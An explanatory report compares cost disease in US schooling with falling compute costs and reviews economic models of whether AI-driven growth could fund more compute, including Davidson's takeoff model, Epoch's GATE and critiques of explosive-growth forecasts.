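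The best long record of results is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal program that has given comparable reading and mathematics tests since the early 1970s. In the 2025 results, the reading score for 13-year-olds was not significantly different from the 1971 score, and their mathematics score was higher than in 1973. Chalkbeat's *New NAEP scores offer optimism for younger students but warning signs* (2026) describes their reading as essentially unchanged in 50 years. Scores rose between about 2004 and 2012 and then fell, and both were lower in 2025 than in 2020.

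Younger children have done better recently. The National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments Show Different Trends for 9- and 13-Year-Olds* (2026) reports that 9-year-olds gained 4 points in both math and reading between 2022 and 2025. Anderson's *The Nation's Report Card details long-term trends in math and reading* says there are no 2025 results for 17-year-olds because the Department of Education didn't fund that test.

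This record looks worse in reading than in mathematics. *U.S. School Finance* (Handel and Hanushek, 2022) measures changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores are spread. Between 1990 and 2022, fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.72 standard deviations, which would put the average student of 2022 ahead of about three-quarters of the students of 1990. Eighth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.33. Reading scores rose by only 0.02 in fourth grade and 0.01 in eighth from 1992 to 2022, because the pandemic erased nearly all the earlier gains. Spending per pupil rose by about half over those three decades.

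Helland and Tabarrok conclude that no measure of school quality has improved enough to justify a fivefold increase in cost since 1950. That is true, but test scores can't be expected to rise in proportion to spending. NAEP's scale runs from 0 to 500 and average scores are above 200, so scores can't rise fivefold however much students learn.

### Whether extra money helps students

National trends can't show what effect the extra school spending had, because families, neighborhoods and the mix of students also changed, and scores might have fallen without the spending. Researchers therefore look for cases where some schools received more money for reasons unrelated to their students' progress, such as a court ruling or a change in a state's funding formula.

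Eric Hanushek, an economist at Stanford, has long doubted that more money reliably improves schools. In a brief for the Cato Institute, he and Handel review modern studies and report that the median estimate from 16 US studies of test scores is a gain of 0.07 standard deviations for each 10% increase in spending. The estimates range from a loss of 0.244 to a gain of 0.543, and seven of the 16 are indistinguishable from zero. About half of the variation comes from real differences between the cases studied and the rest from imprecise estimates. Handel and Hanushek conclude that results depend mainly on how schools use the money, and that research has not yet identified which uses work.

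Jackson and Mackevicius (2024), in *What Impacts Can We Expect from School Spending Policy?*, are more optimistic. They find that, on average, spending an extra $1,000 per pupil for four years raises test scores by 0.0316 standard deviations and the proportion of students who go to college by 2.8 percentage points.

The two teams' averages are close. At current spending, a 10% increase is about $1,760 per pupil, so Jackson and Mackevicius's figure implies a gain of about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with Handel and Hanushek's 0.07. The match is rough because the underlying studies cover different periods of extra spending. The teams disagree mainly about whether an average is a useful guide when results vary so much. Brookings (2025) describes a consensus that extra funding helps on average, though how much it helps and under what conditions remain open questions. In *Fixing Schools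 through Finance*, Hanushek accepts that more resources probably help but argues that how schools spend money generally matters more than how much they spend.

These estimates fit the national record reasonably well. Spending per pupil rose by about $5,800 between 1990–91 and 2021–22. At 0.0316 standard deviations per $1,000, that increase would raise scores by about 0.18 standard deviations. Actual gains were larger in mathematics and smaller in reading.

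Test scores may also miss much of the benefit. *The Effects of School Spending on Educational and Economic Outcomes* (Jackson, Johnson and Persico, 2015) used changes in spending caused by school finance reforms to measure the effects on children once they were adults. Spending 10% more in each of the twelve years of school led to 0.27 more years of education, 7.25% higher wages and a fall of 3.67 percentage points in the yearly rate of adult poverty. The effects were much stronger for children from low-income families. At today's spending, a 10% increase for twelve years would cost about $21,000 per pupil. If the effect on wages is still the same, someone who would otherwise earn $50,000 a year would earn about $3,600 more.

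So school spending has produced gains, but they are small for the amounts involved, and measuring them took decades of argument.

### Higher pay, more staff or waste

Helland and Tabarrok find little support for the view of many critics that education costs have risen because of waste, above all on administrators and, at universities, on luxuries such as climbing walls. Public schools have only about 0.4 principals and administrators per 100 students. At public universities, administration stayed close to 16% of spending from 1980 to 2014, while the share for running buildings and equipment fell from 9% to about 7%. Costs have also risen at similar rates in government schools, which face little competition, and in universities, which face a lot. It is hard to see why waste would grow at the same pace in both.

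They attribute the increase to higher pay for teachers and more teachers per pupil. Between 1950 and 2013, real spending per pupil rose 5.5-fold, while spending on instruction per teacher rose 2.6-fold, mostly because of higher pay and benefits. Instruction's share of all spending stayed close to 53%, so the number of teachers and classroom aides per pupil must have roughly doubled (5.5 / 2.6 = 2.1).

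Strictly speaking, only the 2.6-fold rise is cost disease. It accounts for a little under three-fifths of the total on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from hiring more people to teach each child. Helland and Tabarrok treat the extra hiring as a choice richer societies make. Someone who doubts that smaller classes help could equally call it waste, and Handel and Hanushek find no clear evidence for reducing class sizes.

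The timing broadly fits Baumol's explanation. School costs grew fastest before the early 1970s, when productivity in the rest of the US economy was also growing fast. But the explanation fits recent years less well. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, real salaries per pupil hardly changed between 2009–10 and 2022–23, and accounted for only about 5% of the increase in spending. Employee benefits accounted for 45% and purchased services for 35%.

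Kling, in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, offers another explanation for much of the rise in the price of education and health care: governments subsidize demand while restricting supply. He acknowledges the difficulty that health spending has risen at the same rate in most developed countries, though their policies may differ less than they seem to. An article on Econlib objects that Helland and Tabarrok tested whether prices rose most in the industries with the largest increases in regulation, but not whether they rose most where government funding was high or growing.

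These explanations can all be partly right. Public money may help explain why schools hired twice as many teachers per pupil, while Baumol's effect explains why each teacher costs more.

### How national accounts measure education

Public schools don't sell lessons, so their output has no market price. In the United States and many other countries, statisticians value that output at what the schools cost to run, which is mostly staff pay. They then remove changes in wages and other input prices to get real output, which is therefore roughly a count of the staff and supplies the schools used.

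If a school with 20 teachers hires two more for the same pupils, its recorded output rises by nearly 10%, even if the pupils learn no more. If the 20 teachers get a raise, the accounts record a higher price and no extra output. If they find a way to teach twice as much in the same time, recorded output doesn't change. Some countries, including Britain, partly avoid this problem by counting pupils and adjusting for exam results.

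The input method counts the doubling of teachers per pupil since 1950 as roughly a doubling of teaching per pupil. Slow productivity growth in public education is therefore partly an assumption of the accounts, so evidence for it has to come from test scores and later earnings.

The method also affects GDP. Moore and Nelson report that pay and benefits at public schools came to $668 billion in 2023–24, or about 2.3% of GDP. Hiring 10% more staff would therefore add about 0.2% to measured real GDP, whether or not students learned more, but would add no computing capacity.

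### Where compute differs from teaching

A fair comparison between computing and education would set FLOP beside hours of teaching, because both are inputs to something else that people want. A FLOP is the same arithmetic step in 2026 as it was in 1970, but there is no agreed unit of learning. An hour of teaching has become much more expensive since 1950, while computation has become vastly cheaper. On AI chips, a dollar bought about 49% more computation each year from 2023 to 2025.

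Helland and Tabarrok explain slow productivity growth in services by noting that labor is sometimes the product itself rather than a means of making it. This also explains why education and computing power differ. People who book a massage or a music lesson are paying for someone's time and attention, so a provider can't cut the time without giving them less. People who rent a chip don't care how many hours went into making it, so chip makers can replace workers with machines. They can also spread their engineers' pay over millions of chips.

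Like the shirt factory in Baumol's account, computing has fast productivity growth, which helps raise wages and so makes teaching more expensive.

Chips are also traded worldwide. A school has to hire teachers at local wages, but a company in Virginia can buy chips made in Taiwan, or rent computing from another country. A country can therefore benefit from the world's most productive chip factories without having any of its own, unless export controls prevent it.

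A simple formula shows how much this matters for economic growth. Suppose a buyer spends a constant share of GDP on something, and a fraction *a* of its cost rises in line with wages while the rest rises with prices in general. Then

g(Q) = g(Y) − a × g(w)

where Q is the quantity bought, Y is real GDP and w is the real wage. If higher productivity raises both GDP and wages by 3% a year, the quantity grows by 3% × (1 − a).

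Pay and benefits make up 77% of public schools' day-to-day spending, so if wages rise with the economy, 3% growth buys only about 0.7% more schooling inputs a year. About a third of a data center's construction cost is for buildings and power infrastructure. Even if that whole third rose with wages, 3% growth would buy 2% more computing capacity a year, before counting any improvement in chips.

(If the economy grows because it has more workers, wages need not rise. Growth of 3% could then buy 3% more of either.)

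### Buildings, power and computation per watt

Data centers still depend on industries where productivity rises slowly. They need electricians and construction workers, who also build houses, and power from a grid that takes years to expand. Chip design needs engineers whose pay rises with the rest of the economy, and sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more of them.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. An H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a fairly typical price for US industry, that comes to 12 cents per hour, or about 5% of the $2.35 an hour it cost to rent the chip in March 2026. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of computing by about 5%.

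Buildings and power infrastructure matter more, but the same site can do more computation with each new generation of chips. According to Nvidia's specifications, a GB300 does about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100. It uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rack, compared with about 1.3 kilowatts for an H100 in a standard server. Computation per watt therefore rose about 1.6-fold in roughly three years, or 18% a year.

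If the cost of a site per megawatt rises 3% a year after inflation and computation per watt rises 18%, the site cost per unit of computing falls 13% a year (1.03 / 1.18 = 0.87). Construction costs per megawatt would have to rise 18% a year, doubling about every four years, to cancel the efficiency gain.

The site still slows the overall improvement, because chips get cheaper faster than buildings do. In this example, equipment makes up 68% of the cost of a new data center and the site makes up 32%. Computing per dollar of equipment rises by 30% a year, about the average for GPUs from 2006 to 2022. If site costs per unit of computing fell just as fast, a dollar would buy 13.8 times as much capacity after ten years. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

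| Yearly rise in site cost per megawatt, after inflation | Yearly rise in computation per watt | Capacity per dollar after ten years (today = 1) | Site's part of the total cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | 12.4 | 39% |
| 3% | 18% | 7.6 | 62% |
| 10% | 18% | 4.8 | 76% |
| 3% | 0% | 2.1 | 90% |

The second row shows a mild case of Baumol's effect inside the data center. As chips become cheap, the slowly improving part comes to make up most of the cost, and overall improvement gradually slows toward that part's rate. Capacity per dollar still rises more than sevenfold in a decade. In the last row, where chips stop becoming more efficient, capacity per dollar only doubles, because each unit of computing needs as much building and power on a new chip as on an old one. Progress in computation per watt therefore matters more to the comparison with education than construction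 wages do.

The table somewhat exaggerates the site's importance, because a building can last for decades and house several generations of chips. The table also assumes that developers can get as many sites as they are willing to pay for.

### Shortages and diminishing benefits

During a shortage of sites or chips, extra spending can raise prices without buying more computing power, much as a school district can raise teachers' pay without getting any more teachers. The shortage eases when new factories and data centers open. Cost disease continues even when the supply of teachers grows, because a larger supply doesn't make each teacher teach faster.

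Kling's explanation for school costs could apply to compute for longer. If governments subsidized data centers while permit rules and slow grid connections limited how many companies could build, much of the subsidy would go to the owners of existing sites. Governments could change the policies that caused this.

AI development most resembles education in that results grow much more slowly than the input. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that 1% more training compute lengthens an AI system's time horizon by about 0.45%, so ten times as much compute makes it only 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same. But an AI developer, unlike a school district, has been able to get ten times as much compute within a few years.

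Even very capable AI might add less to the economy than you would expect from its abilities. In a 2023 essay skeptical of explosive growth, Ramani and Wang apply Baumol's reasoning to an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. They suggest that if AI makes writing 100 times faster and leaves construction unchanged, the economy might only double in size. This assumes that the two activities take equal amounts of labor at first and that people always want them in the same proportion. A think-piece and a building would then take 1.01 units of labor together instead of 2, so output would rise by a factor of 1.98. Making writing another 100 times faster would add only 1% more.

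People in the real economy can substitute one product for another more easily than that, so the limit is probably less strict. It also limits the value of extra compute rather than the number of FLOP a given budget buys, though buyers who saw little benefit from more compute might eventually spend a smaller share of their income on it.

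## Whether AI-driven growth would pay for more compute

AI could speed up the economic growth that helps pay for compute. If AI systems take over work that people do now, the economy can produce more. Companies can spend part of the extra output on chips and research, which can lead to better AI systems that take over more work. A forecast that assumes 3% growth throughout leaves out this feedback loop.

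The feedback loop between AI-driven growth and spending on compute may be weak. AI might add little to output, people might spend the extra income on other things, or chip makers might be unable to expand fast enough.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) built the loop into a forecast of AI progress. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training the second kind of AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first.

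Three growth rates add up to the growth of effective compute in the largest training run:

g(effective compute) = g(A) + g(e) + g(M)

where A is the quality of algorithms, e is price-performance and M is spending on the run. World output affects M directly:

g(M) = g(GWP) + g(s) + g(f)

where GWP is gross world product, s is the share of it that goes to compute, and f is the fraction of that compute used for the largest run. Output also affects A and e, because it pays for research:

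g(R) = g(GWP) + g(r)

where R is spending on a type of research and r is its share of GWP. In a simplified version of the model, 1% more research eventually improves algorithms by 1.25%. For transistors per chip, the figures of Bloom and colleagues imply about 5%. If GWP grew by 3% a year and all the shares stayed constant, spending would therefore add 3 percentage points a year to the growth of effective compute, algorithms would add nearly 4 and chips would eventually add about 15.

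The gains from research would take decades, though, and would be much smaller if researchers' pay rose as fast as output. AIs doing research would largely avoid the problem of rising pay, because the computation that runs them keeps getting cheaper.

Davidson's full simulation includes AI researchers. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation has separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research, each of which combines capital, human labor and effective compute. Each period's results determine how much capital, compute and automation the economy has in the next.

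The simulation takes about 12 years to get from 20% to 100% automation with human effort alone, and about 5 years when AI helps with research and production. Davidson also ran the model many times with different assumptions, which gave a median of about 3 years and an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

Most of that speed-up must come from AI doing research, because a larger economy contributes little over so short a period. Davidson estimated that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion. If the share of output spent on compute stays constant, that buys 10% more compute, which is 1% of a 10,000-fold increase on a logarithmic scale. Doubling world output would provide only 7.5% of the increase. Using a larger fraction of the world's chips for the largest training run has a much bigger effect. In Davidson's rough calculation,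 which assumes no help from AI, effective compute grows about fivefold a year while developers can keep increasing that fraction, and 2.5-fold a year afterwards.

The model's numbers are now mostly of historical interest because algorithms have improved much faster than Davidson assumed, but its equations still clearly describe how output could affect computing power.

### An economy that chooses how much to invest

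Davidson set rules for how investment would rise. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, an imaginary planner who knows what AI will be able to do chooses how much to invest, aiming to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. The planner divides each year's world output, Y, as follows:

Y = consumption + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K

I_Q is investment in computing equipment and the factories that make it, I_H and I_S are spending on hardware and software research, and I_K is investment in other capital. The model's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), gives the change in the stock of compute, Q, as

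dQ/dt = q × H − δ × Q

where q is what remains of I_Q after the extra cost of expanding quickly, H is the computing capacity that a dollar buys, and δ is the fraction of the stock lost each year as equipment ages. Expanding faster costs more per unit. For ordinary capital, the extra cost is a × I²/(2K), where I is the amount added, K is the existing stock and *a* is a length of time. If *a* is one year, doubling the stock within a year costs 50% more than the equipment alone.

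Epoch AI reports that the planner's investment in compute may exceed 10% of gross world product, about 50 times its share in early 2025, and that growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year. The planner makes most of this investment before AI has produced much, because it expects the returns to come later.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the ideal AI investment for 2025 in the GATE model was $25 trillion. Actual worldwide spending on data centers in 2026 will be about 4% of that. With its default settings, the model predicts world growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They see the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may see something the model leaves out.

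GATE probably understates how hard it is to expand chip production. Nobody could have turned $25 trillion into chips in one year, because the factories didn't exist. GATE treats output as a single good that the planner can either consume or turn into computing equipment, at a cost that rises with the speed of the conversion. In a real economy, AI might mostly produce legal advice and advertising. To get more chips, that economy would have to move engineers, builders and electricity into chip making, or sell the services to someone who supplies chips.

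Epoch AI's documentation describes these numbers as conditional on the model's assumptions and much less reliable than the general pattern, not as forecasts. Some of the model's simplifications make growth too slow, such as leaving out progress in technologies other than AI. Others make it too fast, above all the assumption that AI can do every kind of work without robots or other equipment.

### Kannegieter's critique

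In 2023 Trent Kannegieter reviewed Davidson's report and argued that AI would raise output, and so investment in AI, less than Davidson expected.

Companies will adopt AI that does a job worse than a person if it raises their profits. In Kannegieter's example, a bank pays a trader $100,000 a year and the trader brings in $150,000. If the bank replaces the trader with a program that brings in $140,000 and needs no salary, its profit rises from $50,000 to $140,000, but its output falls by $10,000.

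The economy's total output will not fall if the trader takes a new job that produces more than $10,000 a year. Kannegieter doubted that displaced workers would generally find equally productive work. He cited research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that each additional robot per 1,000 US workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the employed share of the population by 0.2 percentage points.

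He also argued that automated work shrinks as a share of GDP, because its price falls while cost disease makes the remaining human work more expensive. Work that makes up half of today's economy would therefore soon make up much less than half once it was automated. Davidson had already accepted that the share of income going to automated tasks would fall, but pointed out that total output would still rise.

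GATE's equation for labor shows how both can be true, and how much displaced workers matter. It combines tasks as

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where T is the economy's effective labor and Tᵢ is the amount of task i that people and AI systems perform. The default value of ρ is −0.65, which means that tasks depend on one another and a shortage of one holds back the rest. Suppose AI performs a fraction of the tasks in unlimited quantity, while people do all the others. The table gives the resulting increase in effective labor.

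| Tasks automated | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers never work again |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 30% | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 50% | 5.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 21-fold | 6.4-fold |

In every row, the automated tasks' share of labor income falls to nearly zero, because work in unlimited supply has no price, but effective labor still rises. The shrinking share is therefore not a good reason to expect little growth. What happens to displaced workers matters more. If they all stayed out of work, about 60% of the gain from automating 50% of tasks would disappear. The gains are upper limits, since AI labor is never unlimited and output also needs buildings and machines.

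Kannegieter suggested that a change that would double GDP in Davidson's model might raise it by only 50%, which would dramatically affect the forecast. The direct effect on affordable compute is modest. At a constant compute share, the smaller economy could buy 25% less, but three months of growth at the recent US rate would make up the loss. Lower spending on research would add to the loss. With the multipliers of 1.25 and 5, the economy would eventually have about 88% less effective compute, or a little under one of the four factors of ten in Davidson's gap. But that loss would take decades to develop, while Davidson's model usually crosses the whole gap in a few years.

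Davidson replied that the share of GDP going to AI investment could rise, so that total investment would grow even if GDP didn't. Kannegieter agreed. The reply is convincing while the share is small, and recent US data support it, since the compute share rose more than fivefold in two years while real GDP rose about 5%. It is less convincing once the share is large, because a fivefold rise from 20% would take the whole economy.

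Kannegieter also argued that research money buys less progress when many teams work at the same time and duplicate one another's efforts. This argument had a larger effect on the dates. When he assumed much more duplication in Davidson's model, full automation moved from 2040 to 2045.

### What the owners do with the money

Kannegieter thought automation would also reduce growth by moving income from workers to the owners of capital, who spend a smaller share of it. Lower spending means fewer sales for other companies.

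But money that owners don't spend on consumption can be invested, including in chips. Suppose workers save 5% of their income and owners save 40%. Before the bank replaces its trader, the trader and the owners together save $25,000 a year. Afterwards, even if the trader never works again, the owners save $56,000 a year. Output has fallen by 7%, but the money available for investment has more than doubled.

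Owners won't necessarily put that money into compute. If customers have lost their incomes, companies have less reason to build data centers to serve them, and saving can lead to a slump instead of more investment. People who expect AI to make them much richer also have less reason to save now. The argument therefore shows only that compute investment can rise while output stagnates.

A single country doesn't need to save enough to fund its own investment, because it can borrow abroad. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a 2026 economic model in which AI companies can raise as much money as they want at the going world return, so their investment depends only on how large a boom they expect. The paper behind the model estimates that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies will rise from about $380 billion in 2025 to $1.09 trillion in 2027. The world as a whole can't borrow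 from anyone else, so it still has to save enough to fund its total investment.

In both this model and GATE, companies buy compute before the growth arrives. Expected growth can therefore raise the compute share well before GDP changes, and the share can fall again if growth falls short of expectations.

### How much faster growth would help

If the share of GDP spent on compute and the price-performance of compute stay constant, the amount of compute an economy can afford doubles each time GDP doubles. That takes 23 years at 3% annual growth and 2.6 years at 30%. By comparison, US AI computing capacity grew by 213% a year, doubling about every seven months.

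The next table shows how quickly capacity would double at different rates of economic growth. In every row, price-performance rises by 32% a year after inflation, as it did from 2023 to 2025.

| Real GDP growth per year | GDP doubles in | Capacity doubles in, if the compute share rises by 132% a year | Capacity doubles in, if the compute share is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 7.2 months | 27 months |
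| 10% | 7.3 years | 6.8 months | 22 months |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 6.0 months | 15 months |

Raising GDP growth from 3% to 30% shortens the doubling time of computing capacity by little more than a month while the share of GDP spent on computing is rising quickly, but by a year once that share is constant. With a constant share, GDP growth accounts for nearly half of the growth in capacity at 30%, compared with a tenth at 3%.

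The 30% row is the most uncertain, because growth that fast would change price-performance too. If suppliers couldn't keep up, some of the extra spending would go to higher prices, as it did with H100 rents in early 2026. If AI and robots also built chip factories, price-performance might improve much faster than 32% a year.

### A loop through company revenue

If AI increases the earnings of the companies that build it, they can buy more compute even without a noticeable rise in GDP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in which output can mean either a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue.

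They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. They begin with the loop in which better AI improves algorithms, which in turn improve AI, and measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. On that estimate, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive (1% / 0.065 = 15.4%).

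The actual figure has been at most about 9% per index point. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that its AI made them four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a gain of 16 index points since February 2025 (4^(1/16) = 1.09). They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would make the true figure lower. But the loop seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

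Cunningham and colleagues then add the loops in which output pays for compute. They don't put numbers into this fuller condition, but their other estimates allow a rough attempt. Leaving out data, it becomes

6.5 × [p + y × (1 + m)] > 1

where p is the gain in research productivity from one more index point, y is the gain in output, and m is the share of research spending that goes to compute. With a p of 0.087 and an m of two-thirds, y has to be about 4%. Output would have had to rise by about 90% over the 16 points.

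GDP has come nowhere near that. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has roughly tripled every year, well above the 90% mark. This doesn't show that the loop already sustains itself for those companies, because some of the growth comes from marketing, new products and customers slowly discovering what earlier models could do. Much of the money for compute comes from investors rather than customers.

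In the identity C = Y × s × e, the loop through GDP raises Y, while the loop through company revenue mostly raises s, because customers spend money on AI that they would have spent on something else. The revenue loop is far faster now, but it must slow once AI's share of people's spending reaches its limit. After that, further growth in spending on compute depends on Y. Among the main arguments against a lasting acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues include the possibility that productivity will grow too slowly to support ever larger investments, so that developers "run out of GDP."

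### Decisive progress before GDP accelerates

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that GDP is a poor guide to how close the world is to a decisive change. He thought the most important moment was when people lose the chance to influence how advanced AI turns out. That could happen before AI has any large effect on output, for example if a developer had built very capable AI but other companies had not yet had time to adopt it.

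He compared this with European colonization. By 1700, European powers already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world output was still growing roughly as it had since antiquity, and its growth accelerated only around 1850. Someone who waited for that acceleration would have noticed the shift in power about 150 years late.

One reader replied that Europe's economy was already growing unusually fast by 1700. If so, people could have seen a warning in output, but only if they looked at Europe specifically. The equivalent today would be to watch the revenue and computing capacity of AI companies instead of GDP.

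Cunningham and colleagues give a more specific reason why GDP might lag. AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making algorithms more efficient. The research loop depends on those abilities, but most of the economy needs broader ones, so AI research could accelerate while output did not.

Delays in adopting AI would have a similar effect. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer criticized Davidson's report for leaving such delays out of its model. If companies always need at least a year to reorganize around a new AI system, output can't keep accelerating as quickly as the technology does.

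Kokotajlo's argument implies that a forecaster could correctly predict 3% GDP growth and still miss a rapid advance in AI. It also implies that a developer close to such an advance couldn't count on a booming economy to pay for the last few training runs.

### Explosive growth

Economists usually call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year. The main argument that AI could cause such growth is that AI workers are much easier to add than human ones. It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a person, while a company can run another copy of an AI system as soon as it has a chip.

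Suppose machines could do all work, including building more machines. Output would then be proportional to the stock of machines, and the economy's growth rate would be

g = i × b − d

where i is the share of output invested, b is the yearly output per dollar of machines, and d is the fraction of machines that wear out each year. If b is one-third, i is 25% and d is 5%, growth is about 3%. If machines produced their own cost in a year (a b of 1), 40% investment and 10% wear would give growth of 30%. So automation alone isn't enough for explosive growth: the machines also have to pay for themselves quickly.

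Economists disagree about how much automating research would add to growth. A review by Trammell and Korinek finds that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research might not do so alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about research because they combine several feedback loops. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Real growth can't be infinite, so the result means the model breaks down after a period of extremely fast growth.

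Forethought, a research organization, estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress. Its estimates are about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. Chip production depends most on economic output because it requires building factories.

Potlogea and Ho had expected cost disease to restrain growth more than it does in GATE. With the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do 50% to 70%. They then made the model more cautious by assuming that investors saw a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, that companies captured only part of the benefit of their research, and that displaced workers never changed jobs. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

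These results all depend on AI doing a large part of the world's work cheaply, including physical work. The models mostly leave out the time it takes to build robots, test medicines or change regulations. Politics can also slow the supply of compute. According to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

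Acemoglu expects AI to raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years. Potlogea and Ho think that confident skeptics and confident believers both claim to know too much. They seem right, because the models' predictions for 2025 to 2027 were badly wrong about both investment and growth, and AI's measured effects on GDP so far are weak evidence of what AI that could do half of all work would do to growth.

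The disagreement matters a great deal for long-range forecasts of compute. If the share of the economy spent on compute stayed constant, Acemoglu's 2% would buy about 2% more computing, which is roughly what three weeks of growth at 36% a year would add. Ten years of 30% growth would buy about ten times as much computing as ten years of 3% growth, even if chips improved no faster.
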